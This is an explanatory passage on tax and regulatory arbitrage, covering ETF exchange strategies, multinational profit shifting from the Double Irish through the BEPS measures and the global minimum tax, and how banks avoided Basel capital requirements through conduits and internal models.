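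The notice did not list any of these transactions, which after *Mann Construction* would probably have required regulations first. Almazora reports that the IRS and Treasury may still list them, and that new guidance could apply retroactively. Still, the Treasury has acted while the market is fairly young. Sponsors have used section 351 to launch more than 100 ETFs since 2021, with over $20 billion in assets, although many of those launches may have been conventional ones that the notice does not target.

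Advisers began looking for the limits of the ruling almost immediately. In October, Almazora (2026) reported in *351 exchanges still viable after IRS ruling, says Baird planning leader* that a planning executive at the wealth manager Baird had told clients' advisers the exchanges remained viable. The notice takes no position on investors who contribute assets that suit the fund's strategy and that the fund expects to keep. Speck (2026), in *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies*, considers the government's case strong on the facts in the ruling but open to challenge on others, because the court decisions behind it depend heavily on detail. He expects planners to adjust the timing and avoid formal commitments. For instance, a fund might hold the old shares for a year without promising to exchange them. The IRS would then have to prove that the later exchange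 was planned from the beginning.

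## Multinational profit shifting and the BEPS project

The ETF strategies relied only on American law, so the IRS could answer them by itself. Multinational groups can combine the laws of several countries and use a gap that no single legislature created. Profit shifting means reporting profits in a low-tax country when the activity that earned them took place elsewhere. Groups usually do it through payments between their own companies, such as interest on an internal loan or a royalty for using a patent. One company deducts the payment in a high-tax country, and another receives it in a low-tax one.

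Most countries require companies in a group to charge each other the prices that unrelated companies would have agreed on. This rule works for goods such as steel, which have a market price, but less well for the rights to a search engine, which the owner would never license to an unrelated company.

### The Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich

Countries use different tests to decide where a company is resident for tax. Ireland inherited a test from British case law based on where managers ran the company. The United States uses the place where the company is registered. A company registered in Dublin but run from Bermuda could therefore be resident in Bermuda under Irish law and in Ireland under American law.

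An American group using the Double Irish needed one company of this kind, which held its patents and software rights, and an ordinary Irish operating company, which dealt with customers. The Dutch company between them was the "sandwich". Suppose the operating company has 110 left after its other costs.

1. The American parent transfers the rights for markets outside the United States to the rights company, which licenses them to the Dutch company. The Dutch company licenses them to the operating company.
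2. The operating company pays the Dutch company a royalty of 100 and deducts it.
3. The Dutch company keeps 1 and pays the remaining 99 to the rights company.
4. The rights company keeps the 99 in Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax.

| | Income | Royalty paid | Taxable profit | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating company (Ireland, 12.5%) | 110 | 100 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Dutch company (Netherlands, 25%) | 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.25 |
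| Rights company (run from Bermuda, 0%) | 99 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Whole group | | | 110 | 1.50 |

The group pays 1.4 percent tax on its profit of 110. Without the royalties, it would owe Ireland 13.75 in tax. E-Commerce Times traced the same route for an advertisement sold in Germany, where the tax rate was higher than Ireland's.

The Dutch company's purpose was to avoid a withholding tax. Ireland could withhold 20 percent of a patent royalty paid directly to Bermuda, but an EU directive barred it from taxing royalties paid to a related company in another member state. The Netherlands did not tax royalties paid abroad.

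As a defence, American law taxed a parent immediately on certain royalties that its foreign subsidiaries received from each other. But as Heather Self of the law firm Pinsent Masons explained, the United States treated both subsidiaries as Irish, and payments between companies in the same country could be exempt. From 1997, "check-the-box" regulations also let a group choose not to have a subsidiary treated as a separate company for American tax. The royalties then no longer counted for American tax, and the parent owed tax there only when it brought the profit home.

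*Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) needed about a dozen legal sources to model the scheme, including a 1906 British court decision, the EU directive, Dutch corporate tax law and the check-the-box regulations. Most of these had a sensible purpose. The directive, for example, kept two member states from both taxing the same royalty.

Ireland, the Netherlands or the United States could have stopped the scheme by changing one rule, but none had a strong reason to. Ireland gained jobs and some tax from it, and the United States might have put its own companies at a disadvantage to foreign rivals by changing its rule. Germany, where the advertiser was based, lost revenue, but the scheme didn't depend on a German rule that Germany could change.

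### Ireland's closure and its successors

On October 14, 2014, the Irish finance minister, Michael Noonan, announced that companies registered in Ireland would also be tax resident there, as Tax Journal's *Eire block double Irish loophole* (2014) reported. The rule applied to new companies from January 1, 2015. Existing companies could keep the old treatment until the end of 2020, unless they changed owners and made a major change to their business. Companies registered in the eleven weeks between the announcement and the start date could also keep it until then.

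A later finance minister told parliament that the Double Irish was never "part of the Irish tax offering". He said that advisers had designed such schemes around mismatches between countries' tax rules, and often around gaps in American anti-avoidance rules (Oireachtas, 2018). That was true, but the mismatch also depended on Ireland's residence test, and Ireland ended the scheme by changing that test.

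According to International Tax Review's *Ireland*, a company could still be non-resident under the new rule if a tax treaty assigned its residence to another country. By May 2015, The Tax Adviser was describing how to use this exception. Many Irish treaties assigned a company resident in two countries to the one where its managers effectively ran it, and treaties override Irish domestic law.

Malta suited this purpose. If the managers of the rights company moved from Bermuda to Malta, Malta's treaty with Ireland made the company resident in Malta for tax purposes. Malta taxed a foreign-registered company's foreign income only if the company brought the money into Malta, so the 99 could again go untaxed. Critics called this the "Single Malt", and Ireland and Malta agreed in 2018 to stop it.

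Other groups moved their rights into Ireland. Suppose the operating company buys the rights from its sister company for 1,500 and deducts the price over 15 years, or 100 a year. With income of 110, it again pays 1.25 in tax. The 2014 legislation that closed the Double Irish made this more attractive by letting the deduction cover all the income from the rights instead of 80 percent. Ireland restored the 80 percent limit for rights bought from October 2017 onward. Under that limit, 22 of the 110 is taxable and the company pays 2.75, or 2.5 percent of its income.

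The Single Malt was a loophole by most definitions. The deduction for buying rights is harder to classify, because the Irish parliament created it on purpose and set its limits. It may still have cost other countries as much tax revenue as the Single Malt did.

### The BEPS measures, channel by channel

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the G20 launched their project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS) in 2013 and published its measures in 2015. Most of the measures each addressed one method of shifting profit. The EU made several of them binding through the 2016 directive that also contains its GAAR.

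Interest payments were an easy way to shift profits. Suppose a subsidiary in a high-tax country earns 100 before interest, tax and depreciation, and owes 60 in interest to a sister company in a haven. The EU directive limits its deduction for net interest to 30 percent of those earnings, so it can deduct only 30. *More Is Not Always Better* (Koch, Rehrl and Spengel, 2026), a review of the EU's rules and the research on them, reports that 18 percent of EU and other OECD countries had earnings-based limits of this kind in 2014, and 86 percent had them in 2026. Studies consistently find that limits on interest deductions reduce lending within corporate groups.

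Controlled foreign company (CFC) rules let a parent company's home country tax certain income of a low-taxed subsidiary as if the parent had earned it. They mainly cover income that is easy to move, such as interest and royalties. The share of EU members with CFC rules rose from 56 percent in 2014 to 100 percent by 2020.

A threshold usually decides which subsidiaries count as low-taxed. Suppose the parent's country taxes profits at 25 percent and its CFC rule covers subsidiaries taxed below 15 percent. The group then pays 25 in total tax on a profit of 100 in a subsidiary taxed at 5 percent. If it moves the profit to a subsidiary taxed at 16 percent, it pays 16, and the parent's country collects nothing. Hansen, Merlo and Wamser (2024), one of the studies that Koch and colleagues review, found across many countries that profits fell in the subsidiaries the rules covered and rose in those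 just above the threshold, with no significant rise at the parent. In an earlier study, Clifford found that some profit did return, with financial profits in the ultimate owner's country up by 4.4 percent.

The directive let each country choose how to define the income it would tax. About half the members list categories of passive income and exempt subsidiaries with real economic activity. Others tax income from "non-genuine" arrangements and leave the term vague. Gschossmann and Pfrang (2024) found that groups reacted more sharply to the precise version. Groups owned fewer of the subsidiaries it covered and spent more on employees in those they kept, with no clear increase in staff numbers or investment. Plausibly, they learned from the list how much activity they needed to show. Critics of precise rules would predict this pattern, although the weaker response to the vague version could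 also mean that it was easy to satisfy.

Hybrid mismatches arise when two countries classify the same instrument or entity differently. Suppose one country treats a payment of 100 as interest and allows a deduction, while the recipient's country treats it as an exempt dividend. At a 25 percent rate, the group saves 25. Under the BEPS rule, the payer's country refuses the deduction. If it doesn't, the recipient's country taxes the payment. Neither country has to change its definition of a loan, and the rule also covers instruments designed after it was written.

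Groups can respond by placing the mismatch between two countries without such rules and linking it to a third country through an ordinary loan. The EU therefore has an "imported mismatch" rule, under which a company may lose its deduction for interest on the ordinary loan if the payments fund a mismatch elsewhere. To comply, companies have to trace payments through countries where they may have little information. In 2026, the European Commission proposed repealing the rule because it found the rule too complex for what it achieved.

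The principal purpose test covers groups that route payments through a country for its treaties. Under the last major measure, country-by-country reporting, groups with yearly revenue above €750 million must report their revenue, profit, tax, staff and assets in each country. Tax authorities exchange the reports and can look for profits in countries where a group has little activity, but the measure doesn't itself close any channel. In 2019, for example, American companies reported $30.7 billion of profit in Bermuda, or about $36 million per employee, according to an analysis described in Time.

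### The 15 percent minimum tax

A multinational could respond to each of these measures by shifting profit through another channel. In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a backstop, often called Pillar Two. It applies to groups above the same €750 million threshold and sets a minimum tax on their profit in each country, however the profit got there. Countries began applying it in 2024.

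A group first adds up its profits and taxes in a country. The effective rate is the tax divided by the profit. If this is below 15 percent,

top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − substance exclusion).

The substance exclusion started at about 10 percent of the group's payroll and 8 percent of its tangible assets in the country, and it falls to 5 percent of each by 2033. Suppose a group earns 100 in a country, pays tax of 5 and has enough staff and machinery for an exclusion of 20. The top-up is 10 percent of the remaining 80, or 8. The group pays 13 in total, because the 20 that the formula attributes to real activity is still taxed at only 5 percent.

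The rights company in the Double Irish had no such activity, so the top-up on its profit of 99 would be 14.85. The operating company would owe another 0.25 because Ireland's 12.5 percent rate is also below the minimum. The group's total tax would rise from 1.50 to 16.60, or about 15 percent of its profit. The calculation doesn't depend on the residence test, the directive or the check-the-box election. But if the profit would otherwise have been taxed at 30 percent in Germany, shifting it still saves about half the tax.

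Three rules determine which country collects the top-up tax. The low-tax country can collect it through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. A low-tax country that doesn't collect the tax may therefore lose the revenue to another country, which gives it a reason to take part that no country had with the Double Irish. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) found that countries were more likely to adopt a domestic top-up tax if their largest investor countries had an income inclusion rule. When the share of top investor countries with the rule was 10 percentage points higher, the probability of adoption was about 8 percentage points higher.

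Low-tax countries have collected a good deal as a result. The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026) reports that Ireland expects €5 billion in 2027 and about €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026), a post that collects reactions, quotes Guernsey's treasury lead as saying that fewer than 10 percent of multinationals were leaving. Havens' revenue is a poor measure of success because it rises if groups pay more on profits they have already shifted and falls if they stop shifting profits.

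### Credits that escape the minimum

The formula makes the treatment of tax credits important. Suppose a company has a profit of 100, owes tax of 15 and receives a credit of 10 for spending on research. Under the minimum tax rules, an ordinary credit reduces the tax. But a credit counts as income if the government will pay it out in cash within a set period, even to a company that owes no tax.

| | Credit reduces tax | Credit counts as income |
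|---|---|---|
| Profit | 100 | 110 |
| Tax | 5 | 15 |
| Effective rate | 5% | 13.6% |
| Top-up tax, with no substance exclusion | 10 | 1.5 |
| Part of the credit the company keeps | 0 | 8.5 |

In both cases the government spends 10, and the company is equally well off before the top-up. One argument for treating them differently is that a refundable credit works like a cash grant, which is normally income. But a country can now protect most of a tax break by paying it as a refundable credit. Koch, Ostermann and Spengel list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Ireland, Israel, the Netherlands and Singapore among the countries that have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify. In 2025 Bermuda introduced a 15 percent tax on large groups, along with credits for employing people and spending money there.

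Here, governments make the substitution. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group directed by the economist Gabriel Zucman, anticipated this in 2023. It estimated that exceptions had halved the likely revenue from the minimum tax, from $270 billion to $135 billion a year, and warned that the agreement legitimised competition through credits. But companies usually have to hire, build or do research to earn these credits, so a shell company that only receives royalties would get little from them. The new competition is therefore less about paper profits than the old one.

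Bloomberg Tax's *Corporates Can Find Ways to Maneuver Around Global Minimum Tax* (2026) describes groups that have also adjusted, by aiming for an effective rate just above 15 percent. The formula averages a group's tax rate across each country, so a group with a profit of 50 taxed at 25 percent can add another 50 taxed at 5 percent in the same country and owe no top-up tax.

Headline tax rates have stopped falling, at least for now. The average rate in OECD countries fell from 24.7 percent in 2015 to 23.3 percent in 2021, then rose to 24.2 percent by 2025. The timing fits the 2021 agreement, but governments also needed money after the pandemic.

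### The side-by-side arrangement

The United States never adopted Pillar Two. Since its 2017 tax reform, it had taxed certain foreign profits of its multinationals every year. In January 2025, President Trump withdrew American support for the agreement and threatened retaliation against countries that applied it to American companies. The G7 countries reached a compromise that June. On January 5, 2026, the OECD announced the details, which 147 countries and territories had agreed to.

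Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, groups with an American parent can choose to be exempt from the income inclusion rule and the undertaxed profits rule. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side by Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026) explains the exemption on the grounds that American law already taxes these profits robustly enough. It applies to financial years from January 1, 2026, and when the OECD announced it, only the United States qualified, according to RSM. The EU has confirmed that the exemption applies under its own rules (Fenwick's *What the OECD’s Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Means for US Multinationals* (2026)). American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes in the countries that have them.

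The American minimum is a little lower, at roughly 12.6 to 14 percent, but the larger difference is that it applies to a group's average tax rate across all foreign countries. Suppose a group earns 100 untaxed in the Cayman Islands and 100 in a country that taxes it at 28 percent. Its average foreign rate is 14 percent, so an American group would owe little or nothing more. A German group would owe a top-up of 15 on the Cayman profit. High taxes in one country can thus reduce the American tax on profits in a haven, as long as the haven has no top-up tax of its own.

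Koch and colleagues name Bermuda and the Cayman Islands as the important gaps for American groups. That is a fair description of the Cayman Islands, but Bermuda's 15 percent tax on large groups works much like a domestic top-up tax, so the size of the remaining gap there depends on Bermuda's tax credits.

The arrangement also includes a safe harbour for certain incentives tied to spending or production, up to a limit based on the company's activity in the country. Governments have promised to review the whole system by 2029 for risks of profit shifting and unfair competition, according to RegFollower. A campaigner quoted in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the minimum tax. Brazil has already asked for the same treatment, and China and India seem to be considering it.

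Koch, Ostermann and Spengel had information on adoption for 218 tax systems in 2026. Only 33 had all three collection rules, and 155 had none.

| | Tax systems with the rule, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | 62 |
| Income inclusion rule | 47 |
| Undertaxed profits rule | 33 |

Most countries that have adopted the two international rules are European. The number of adopters makes the tax look weaker than it is, because many of the 155 are small economies where few large groups report much profit, and a group can owe top-up tax on profits in a country that has adopted none of the rules. Of the 22 places the study classifies as tax havens, 14 have a domestic top-up tax. But the undertaxed profits rule, which is the rule that makes it costly for a parent company's country to stay out, no longer applies to the groups that shifted the most profit.

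### How much profit do multinationals shift?

In the best-known estimate, Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Zucman calculate that multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they earned outside the parent's own country to tax havens in 2015, costing governments around $165 billion. They compare foreign-owned companies in havens with local ones. If local companies earn 40 cents of profit for each dollar of wages and foreign-owned companies earn $4, they treat most of the difference as shifted profit. Some foreign-owned companies may be more profitable, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

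Jennifer Blouin and Leslie Robinson (2025) object that researchers have counted some profits twice. Suppose a subsidiary in Singapore, owned by a holding company in Luxembourg, reports a profit of 100. The holding company may also record 100 in its accounts, as its share of the subsidiary's earnings. Adding the two gives 200, half of it in Luxembourg and apparently untaxed.

The economist Kimberly Clausing estimated that profit shifting cost the United States between $77 billion and $111 billion in 2012. Blouin and Robinson repeated her calculation without the double counting and got about $11 billion. This result applies to the American survey data she used. They warn that similar errors can arise in estimates based on national accounts, such as the 36 percent figure, and in an illustrative comparison the global amount fell by roughly half.

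Studies of British and Austrian tax returns, however, found that company accounts can understate profit shifting, because taxable profits differ from accounting profits. The true figure is probably below 36 percent, but nobody has established how far below. Even 18 percent would be a large share of multinational profit.

European multinationals seem to shift less profit than they used to. Koch and Scheider (2025) studied the tax reconciliations of companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large listed companies. A reconciliation explains why a company's tax differs from the standard rate, and the researchers isolated the items connected with moving income across borders. From 2011 to 2017, these items lowered the average effective tax rate by 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. After 2018, they lowered it by 0.5 to 0.6 points. A company with an annual profit of €1 billion would have saved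 €12–19 million a year in the earlier period and €5–6 million in the later one.

The decline fits the timing of the EU rules, which mostly took effect from 2019, but the study has no comparison group unaffected by the rules. Its data also end in 2020, and its sample of companies can't support a global conclusion. In 2015, American multinationals reported about 54 percent of their foreign profits in havens, twice the share for other multinationals, and accounted for around half of all shifted profit. The EU Tax Observatory estimated that worldwide profit shifting was still about $1 trillion in 2022, though double counting could affect that figure too.

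*MNE Responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper, provides the first direct evidence of the minimum tax's effects. It compares changes in groups just above and just below the €750 million threshold after the tax began in 2024. Effective tax rates rose by about 1.7 percentage points in groups subject to the tax, and the paper found no significant loss of investment or jobs. From these results, the OECD estimated that the tax raised €79–109 billion in its first year, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of global corporate tax revenue, as Thomas reported for Reuters.

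Surveys of companies suggest much less. In one survey, nearly 60 percent of German multinationals expected to owe no top-up tax, and the estimated total for German groups was only €700 million. The 50 largest listed Swiss companies owed 243 million Swiss francs for 2024. Part of the difference may arise because the surveys count only top-up tax, whereas a higher effective rate also includes ordinary tax that groups pay because they have stopped shifting profits or because a haven has raised its rate. The OECD figure also depends on whether groups near the threshold resemble the largest ones, which have access to more havens and better advisers.

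In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, an article from the libertarian Cato Institute, Michel (2026) points out that the minimum tax's first-year revenue is about a third of what the OECD projected in 2023. He also argues that one year is too short to see an effect on investment, and expects investment to eventually fall by about 8 percent. He is right about the timing, but the 8 percent figure is extrapolated from studies of other taxes, and the substance exclusion should soften the effect on factories and staff.

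The OECD now forecasts that the minimum tax, with the side-by-side arrangement in place, will eventually reduce profit shifting by 23 to 45 percent and raise annual corporate tax revenue by 3.2 to 5.4 percent (OECD (2026)).

### What the rules cost

Koch and colleagues argue that adding more rules is no longer worthwhile in the EU. If European groups now cut their effective tax rates by only about half a percentage point through profit shifting, another rule can recover little revenue, while every group still has to comply with all the existing ones.

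Their best evidence concerns the limit on interest deductions, which also applies to ordinary bank loans. De Simone and colleagues (2025) compared companies before and after the EU limit took effect in 2019. Among companies that the limit constrained, investment fell by 18 percent and a measure of risk-taking fell by 13 percent. Because these figures cover only those companies, the effect on the whole economy was much smaller.

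The limit also tightens when earnings fall, which is when companies can least afford it. Suppose a company with no foreign subsidiaries earns 100 and pays a bank 30 in interest, all of which it can deduct. If its earnings fall to 50 in a recession, it can deduct only 15 but still owes the bank 30. At a 25 percent tax rate, it pays 3.75 more than it would without the limit. Koch and colleagues recommend applying the limit only to loans within a group and basing it on the company's equity instead of its earnings. The Commission's 2026 proposals would do part of this by excluding some low-risk bank borrowing.

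They also want the EU to reconsider a rule that makes large groups publish their country-by-country reports. European banks had to start doing this in 2014. One study found that banks with newly exposed haven operations paid more tax, while another found less profit shifting but no consistent change in effective tax rates. Share prices fell when the EU announced the wider rule, even for companies with little presence in havens, perhaps because investors expected competitors to learn from the figures.

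The minimum tax and the CFC rules cover much of the same income, and Koch and colleagues would exempt groups subject to the minimum tax from the CFC rules. They also recommend that the EU repeal the minimum tax, at least if more large economies opt out, arguing that the CFC rules and other measures would still protect revenue. Their own review casts doubt on this argument, because if CFC rules mostly push profits into subsidiaries just above a threshold, a minimum tax that applies in every country is the measure most likely to reduce the gain from moving them there. The argument about competitiveness is stronger, since a European group now faces a country-by-country minimum that its American rival can partly avoid.

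Governments are reluctant to remove either layer yet. In June 2026, an OECD official said that countries preferred to "wait and see" before scaling back the 2015 measures (Bloomberg Law's *OECD Says Earlier Profit-Shifting Standards Should Stay for Now* (2026)).

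## Regulatory arbitrage in bank capital

Banks can move loans to a company or category that faces a lighter rule, much as multinationals move profits. This reduces the capital a bank needs, which is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders and retained profits instead of depositors and other lenders.

### Capital, risk weights and arbitrage

Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, funded with $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital. If borrowers default, shareholders bear the first $8 million of losses. Any further loss falls on the depositors or on whoever insures them, often the state. Regulators therefore set a minimum level of capital. Shareholders usually want less capital, because a profit of $1 million is a return of 12.5 percent on $8 million but 25 percent on $4 million.

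In 1988, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on a common minimum for bank capital, now called Basel I. A bank multiplied each asset by a risk weight and needed capital of at least 8 percent of the total. The weight was zero for the government bonds of most rich countries, 20 percent for claims on those countries' banks, 50 percent for home mortgages and 100 percent for loans to companies. A bank therefore needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million corporate loan.

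Regulatory arbitrage means restructuring an activity so that a lighter rule applies, without much changing its economic substance. A bank that sells a corporate loan outright and buys government bonds needs less capital, but it also stops bearing the borrower's risk. If it sells the loan but promises to cover the buyer's losses, it may need less capital while bearing the same risk. Distinguishing arbitrage from real risk reduction requires comparing the fall in required capital with the fall in the bank's potential losses.

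Banks could also exploit the weights through the loans they kept on their books. Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence on Basel I for the Basel Committee, considered whether banks had shifted to riskier assets within the same weight. Loans to a strong company and to a struggling one both required 8 percent capital, but the struggling company paid more interest. A bank short of capital could raise its capital ratio by selling its safest corporate loans, even though this lowered the average quality of the loans it kept.

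### Kane's regulatory dialectic

In 1977 the economist Edward Kane wrote that controls and market adaptation "chase each other round and round". He called this pattern a "regulatory dialectic", a term he adapted from Hegel. Regulation is the thesis, avoidance and lobbying are the antithesis, and new regulation is the synthesis, which banks then try to avoid.

Kane (1981) argued in *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation* that bank managers adapt faster than their regulators. When technology and markets change quickly, banks respond before regulators do and, in Konrad's terms, the lag grows. Kane (2012) concluded in *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* that the game between banks and regulators has "no stationary equilibrium".

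He also noticed that regulators rarely undo an innovation once many firms use it. For example, American deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, but a private network of more than 3,000 institutions splits large deposits into pieces below that limit and spreads them among its members, so one customer could insure up to $50 million.

The dialectic is closer to a description than a tested theory, since almost any history of rules and responses fits it. But the claim that avoidance is quicker than re-regulation is testable, and the history of off-balance-sheet lending supports it.

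### Moving loans off the balance sheet

David Jones, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, surveyed banks' methods of reducing their required capital in *Emerging Problems with the Basel Capital Accord* (2000). In one method, a bank arranged $100 million of loans through a separate vehicle and agreed to cover the first $10 million of losses. If the bank made the loans and then sold them to the vehicle, American rules required it to hold $8 million of capital. If the vehicle made the loans itself, the rules treated the bank's promise as a guarantee of someone else's assets and required only 8 percent of $10 million, or $800,000. The bank could lose the same amount either way. In 2001, American regulators removed the difference in required capital.

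Jones reported that the ten largest American banking groups had more than $200 billion of securitised assets outstanding in 1998, excluding mortgages. That was over a quarter of their risk-weighted loans on average, although not all of it was arbitrage. He also saw a benefit in arbitrage, because it let banks continue to make safe loans whose risk weights were much too high. He expected the practice to last as long as the weights differed widely from actual risks, much as Ulph expects avoidance wherever there is a tax wedge.

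The largest vehicles of this kind were conduits. A conduit bought loans and securities that matured in three to five years and funded them by selling commercial paper. This was short-term debt that the conduit usually had to replace within a month. The buyers of the paper were mostly money market funds, which wanted something as safe as a deposit, so the sponsoring bank promised to provide funding if the conduit could not sell new paper.

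Under Basel I, banks did not have to hold capital against an undrawn credit line of up to a year, so they wrote 364-day lines and renewed them. The table shows how much capital a sponsor needed for a $100 million corporate loan, assuming the line covered the whole amount and the loan carried the full risk weight.

| Where the loan is held | Capital required |
|---|---|
| On the bank's balance sheet | $8 million |
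| In a conduit, Basel I | 0 |
| In a conduit, US rule from 2004 | $0.8 million |
| In a conduit, Basel II standard approach | $1.6 million |
| In a conduit, Basel II as amended in 2009 | $4 million |

Regulators treated these lines lightly because the bank promised to pay only if the conduit's assets were not in default, so the line seemed to cover a shortage of cash rather than bad loans. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) explains how banks made that condition meaningless. They defined default by a measure that changed slowly, such as a fall in an asset's credit rating below investment grade. Investors who heard bad news could decline to buy new paper, and the bank had to pay them in full before the assets counted as being in default.

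Enron's collapse in 2001 led American accounting regulators to propose that banks put conduits on their balance sheets, because Enron had hidden debts in similar vehicles. Conduits stopped growing. In July 2004, bank regulators decided that even conduits on the balance sheet would not count towards risk-weighted assets, and required the small charge in the table instead. Commercial banks' conduits with liquidity lines then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007.

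American banks also had to meet a separate capital minimum based on total assets, without risk weights. This minimum counted only assets on a bank's balance sheet, so it didn't cover conduits kept off the balance sheet. A bank could keep a conduit off by selling an outside investor a note that absorbed the conduit's expected loss. Expected losses were tiny by historical standards, and one estimate put these notes at about 0.1 percent of conduit assets, so the bank kept nearly all the risk of a severe downturn.

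Acharya and colleagues estimate that a conduit earned its sponsor about 0.1 percent of the conduit's assets a year, or $100,000 on $100 million. Holding $8 million of capital would have cost about $400,000 a year more than borrowing the same money. On these figures, conduits were profitable only because they avoided the capital requirement. The earnings estimate comes from disclosures by two banks, but other evidence also suggests that banks used conduits to avoid the requirement. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more conduits with liquidity lines, but not more conduits with full credit guarantees, which protected investors in much the same way but saved no capital. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators required the same capital for a conduit's assets as for the bank's own, banks sponsored no conduits.

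On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and investors began refusing to buy new conduit paper. The amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December. Investors whose paper was backed by a liquidity line got all their money back. Across all types of conduit, 97.5 percent of the paper avoided default through the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that if the conduits' assets lost between 5 and 15 percent of their value, sponsors lost $68–204 billion and outside investors $1.7–5.2 billion. The loss rates are assumptions, but the split between sponsors and investors follows from the repayment record. The banks still bore the risk of loans that they no longer counted in their capital calculations.

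### Basel II and banks' own models

Well before the crisis, regulators had concluded that the Basel I weights were too crude. According to Ward's *The Supervisory Approach* (2002), the replacement was based on the idea that supervisors should rely less on crude rules and more on banks' own estimates of risk. Ward criticised this approach and, in a response to the proposals, favoured simpler and harsher requirements because supervisors and markets both fail.

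Basel II, which European banks began to adopt in 2007, let a bank choose between fixed weights, called the standard approach, and its own models, which needed a supervisor's approval. The models mainly estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns that probability into a risk weight. A company with a 0.38 percent chance of default gets a weight of about 65 percent, so an unsecured loan of $100 million to it needs $5.2 million of capital. At 0.54 percent, the same loan needs $6.1 million. The formula is steepest for the safest borrowers, so a small cut in their estimated probability of default saves the most capital.

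*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how accurate these estimates were, using the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 chose to use models. Those banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, because supervisors had to approve each model first. They also reported default estimates for the portfolios still under fixed weights, where a low estimate did not reduce the capital they had to hold.

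From 2008 to 2012, banks estimated that an average of 1.8 percent of their loans under approved models would default within a year, but 2.6 percent did. For the same banks' loans under fixed weights, the average estimate was 2.6 percent and the default rate was 2.2 percent. A recession is unlikely to explain the difference, because it would have affected both groups, and the gap persisted during the recovery.

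The two groups of loans could still have gone to different kinds of company. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two model-using banks, where one bank had already moved the loan to an approved model and the other had not. Both banks estimated the same company's chance of default in the same year. The estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower at the bank that had moved the loan, where a lower estimate reduced the capital it had to hold. The difference remained after allowing for general differences between the banks in each year.

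The next table divides the loans under approved models into four equal groups by reported probability of default. For each group, it shows the capital a bank would need for 100 of unsecured lending, calculated first from the bank's own estimates and then from actual defaults.

| Reported probability of default | Capital from estimates | Capital from actual defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 1.9 | 6.1 |
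| 0.1–0.4% | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4–1.1% | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1% | 13.5 | 14.3 |

The shortfall was largest where underestimating risk saved the most capital. In total, these banks would have needed another €34.7 billion, or 76 percent more capital for the unsecured part of the loans. Less well-capitalised banks also reported lower default probabilities for the same company than better-capitalised banks did.

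It is less clear that the banks did this deliberately. When a portfolio moved to an approved model, they did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. The problem was worse in loans made in the year after the reform than in the year before. This could be an innocent winner's curse, in which a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company offers it the best terms and gets the business. But the banks charged more interest on loans under approved models, even to the same company, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. That evidence comes from a small subset of loans, for which the researchers had to work out the interest rates indirectly. Either way, the banks had less capital than the regulators intended.

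Supervisors had approved all of these models. They examined each one separately, often with few defaults as evidence, and did not see the interest rates. The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that kept fixed weights. Some of those loans may have been worth making, and Behn and colleagues do not assess whether the reform did more harm than good.

### Basel III's backstops

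After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee let banks keep using internal models but limited how much the models could lower a bank's capital requirement. These backstops, like the minimum tax on multinationals, apply to the result regardless of how the bank reached it.

The leverage ratio, agreed in 2010, requires a bank to hold high-quality capital equal to at least 3 percent of its total exposures, which are not weighted by risk. Exposures include part of the bank's undrawn credit lines. If a bank also needs capital equal to 8.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, the leverage ratio requires more capital only when those assets are less than about 35 percent of total exposures (3 divided by 8.5).

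Once the output floor agreed in 2017 is fully in force, a bank's models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives 1,000 and the models give 500, the bank must use 725. Its minimum capital at 8 percent is then 58 instead of 40.

The Committee also set a minimum for individual estimates of default probability, which is 0.05 percent for corporate loans. This would have done little in Germany, where the lowest quarter of estimates already averaged 0.06 percent and the actual default rate was 0.53 percent. The output floor is more promising. Most German companies have no credit rating, so the standard weight for an unsecured loan is 100 percent. For a bank holding only such loans, the floor would raise the capital requirement on the lowest quarter from 1.9 to 5.8 percent of the loan amount, close to the 6.1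 percent that actual defaults implied.

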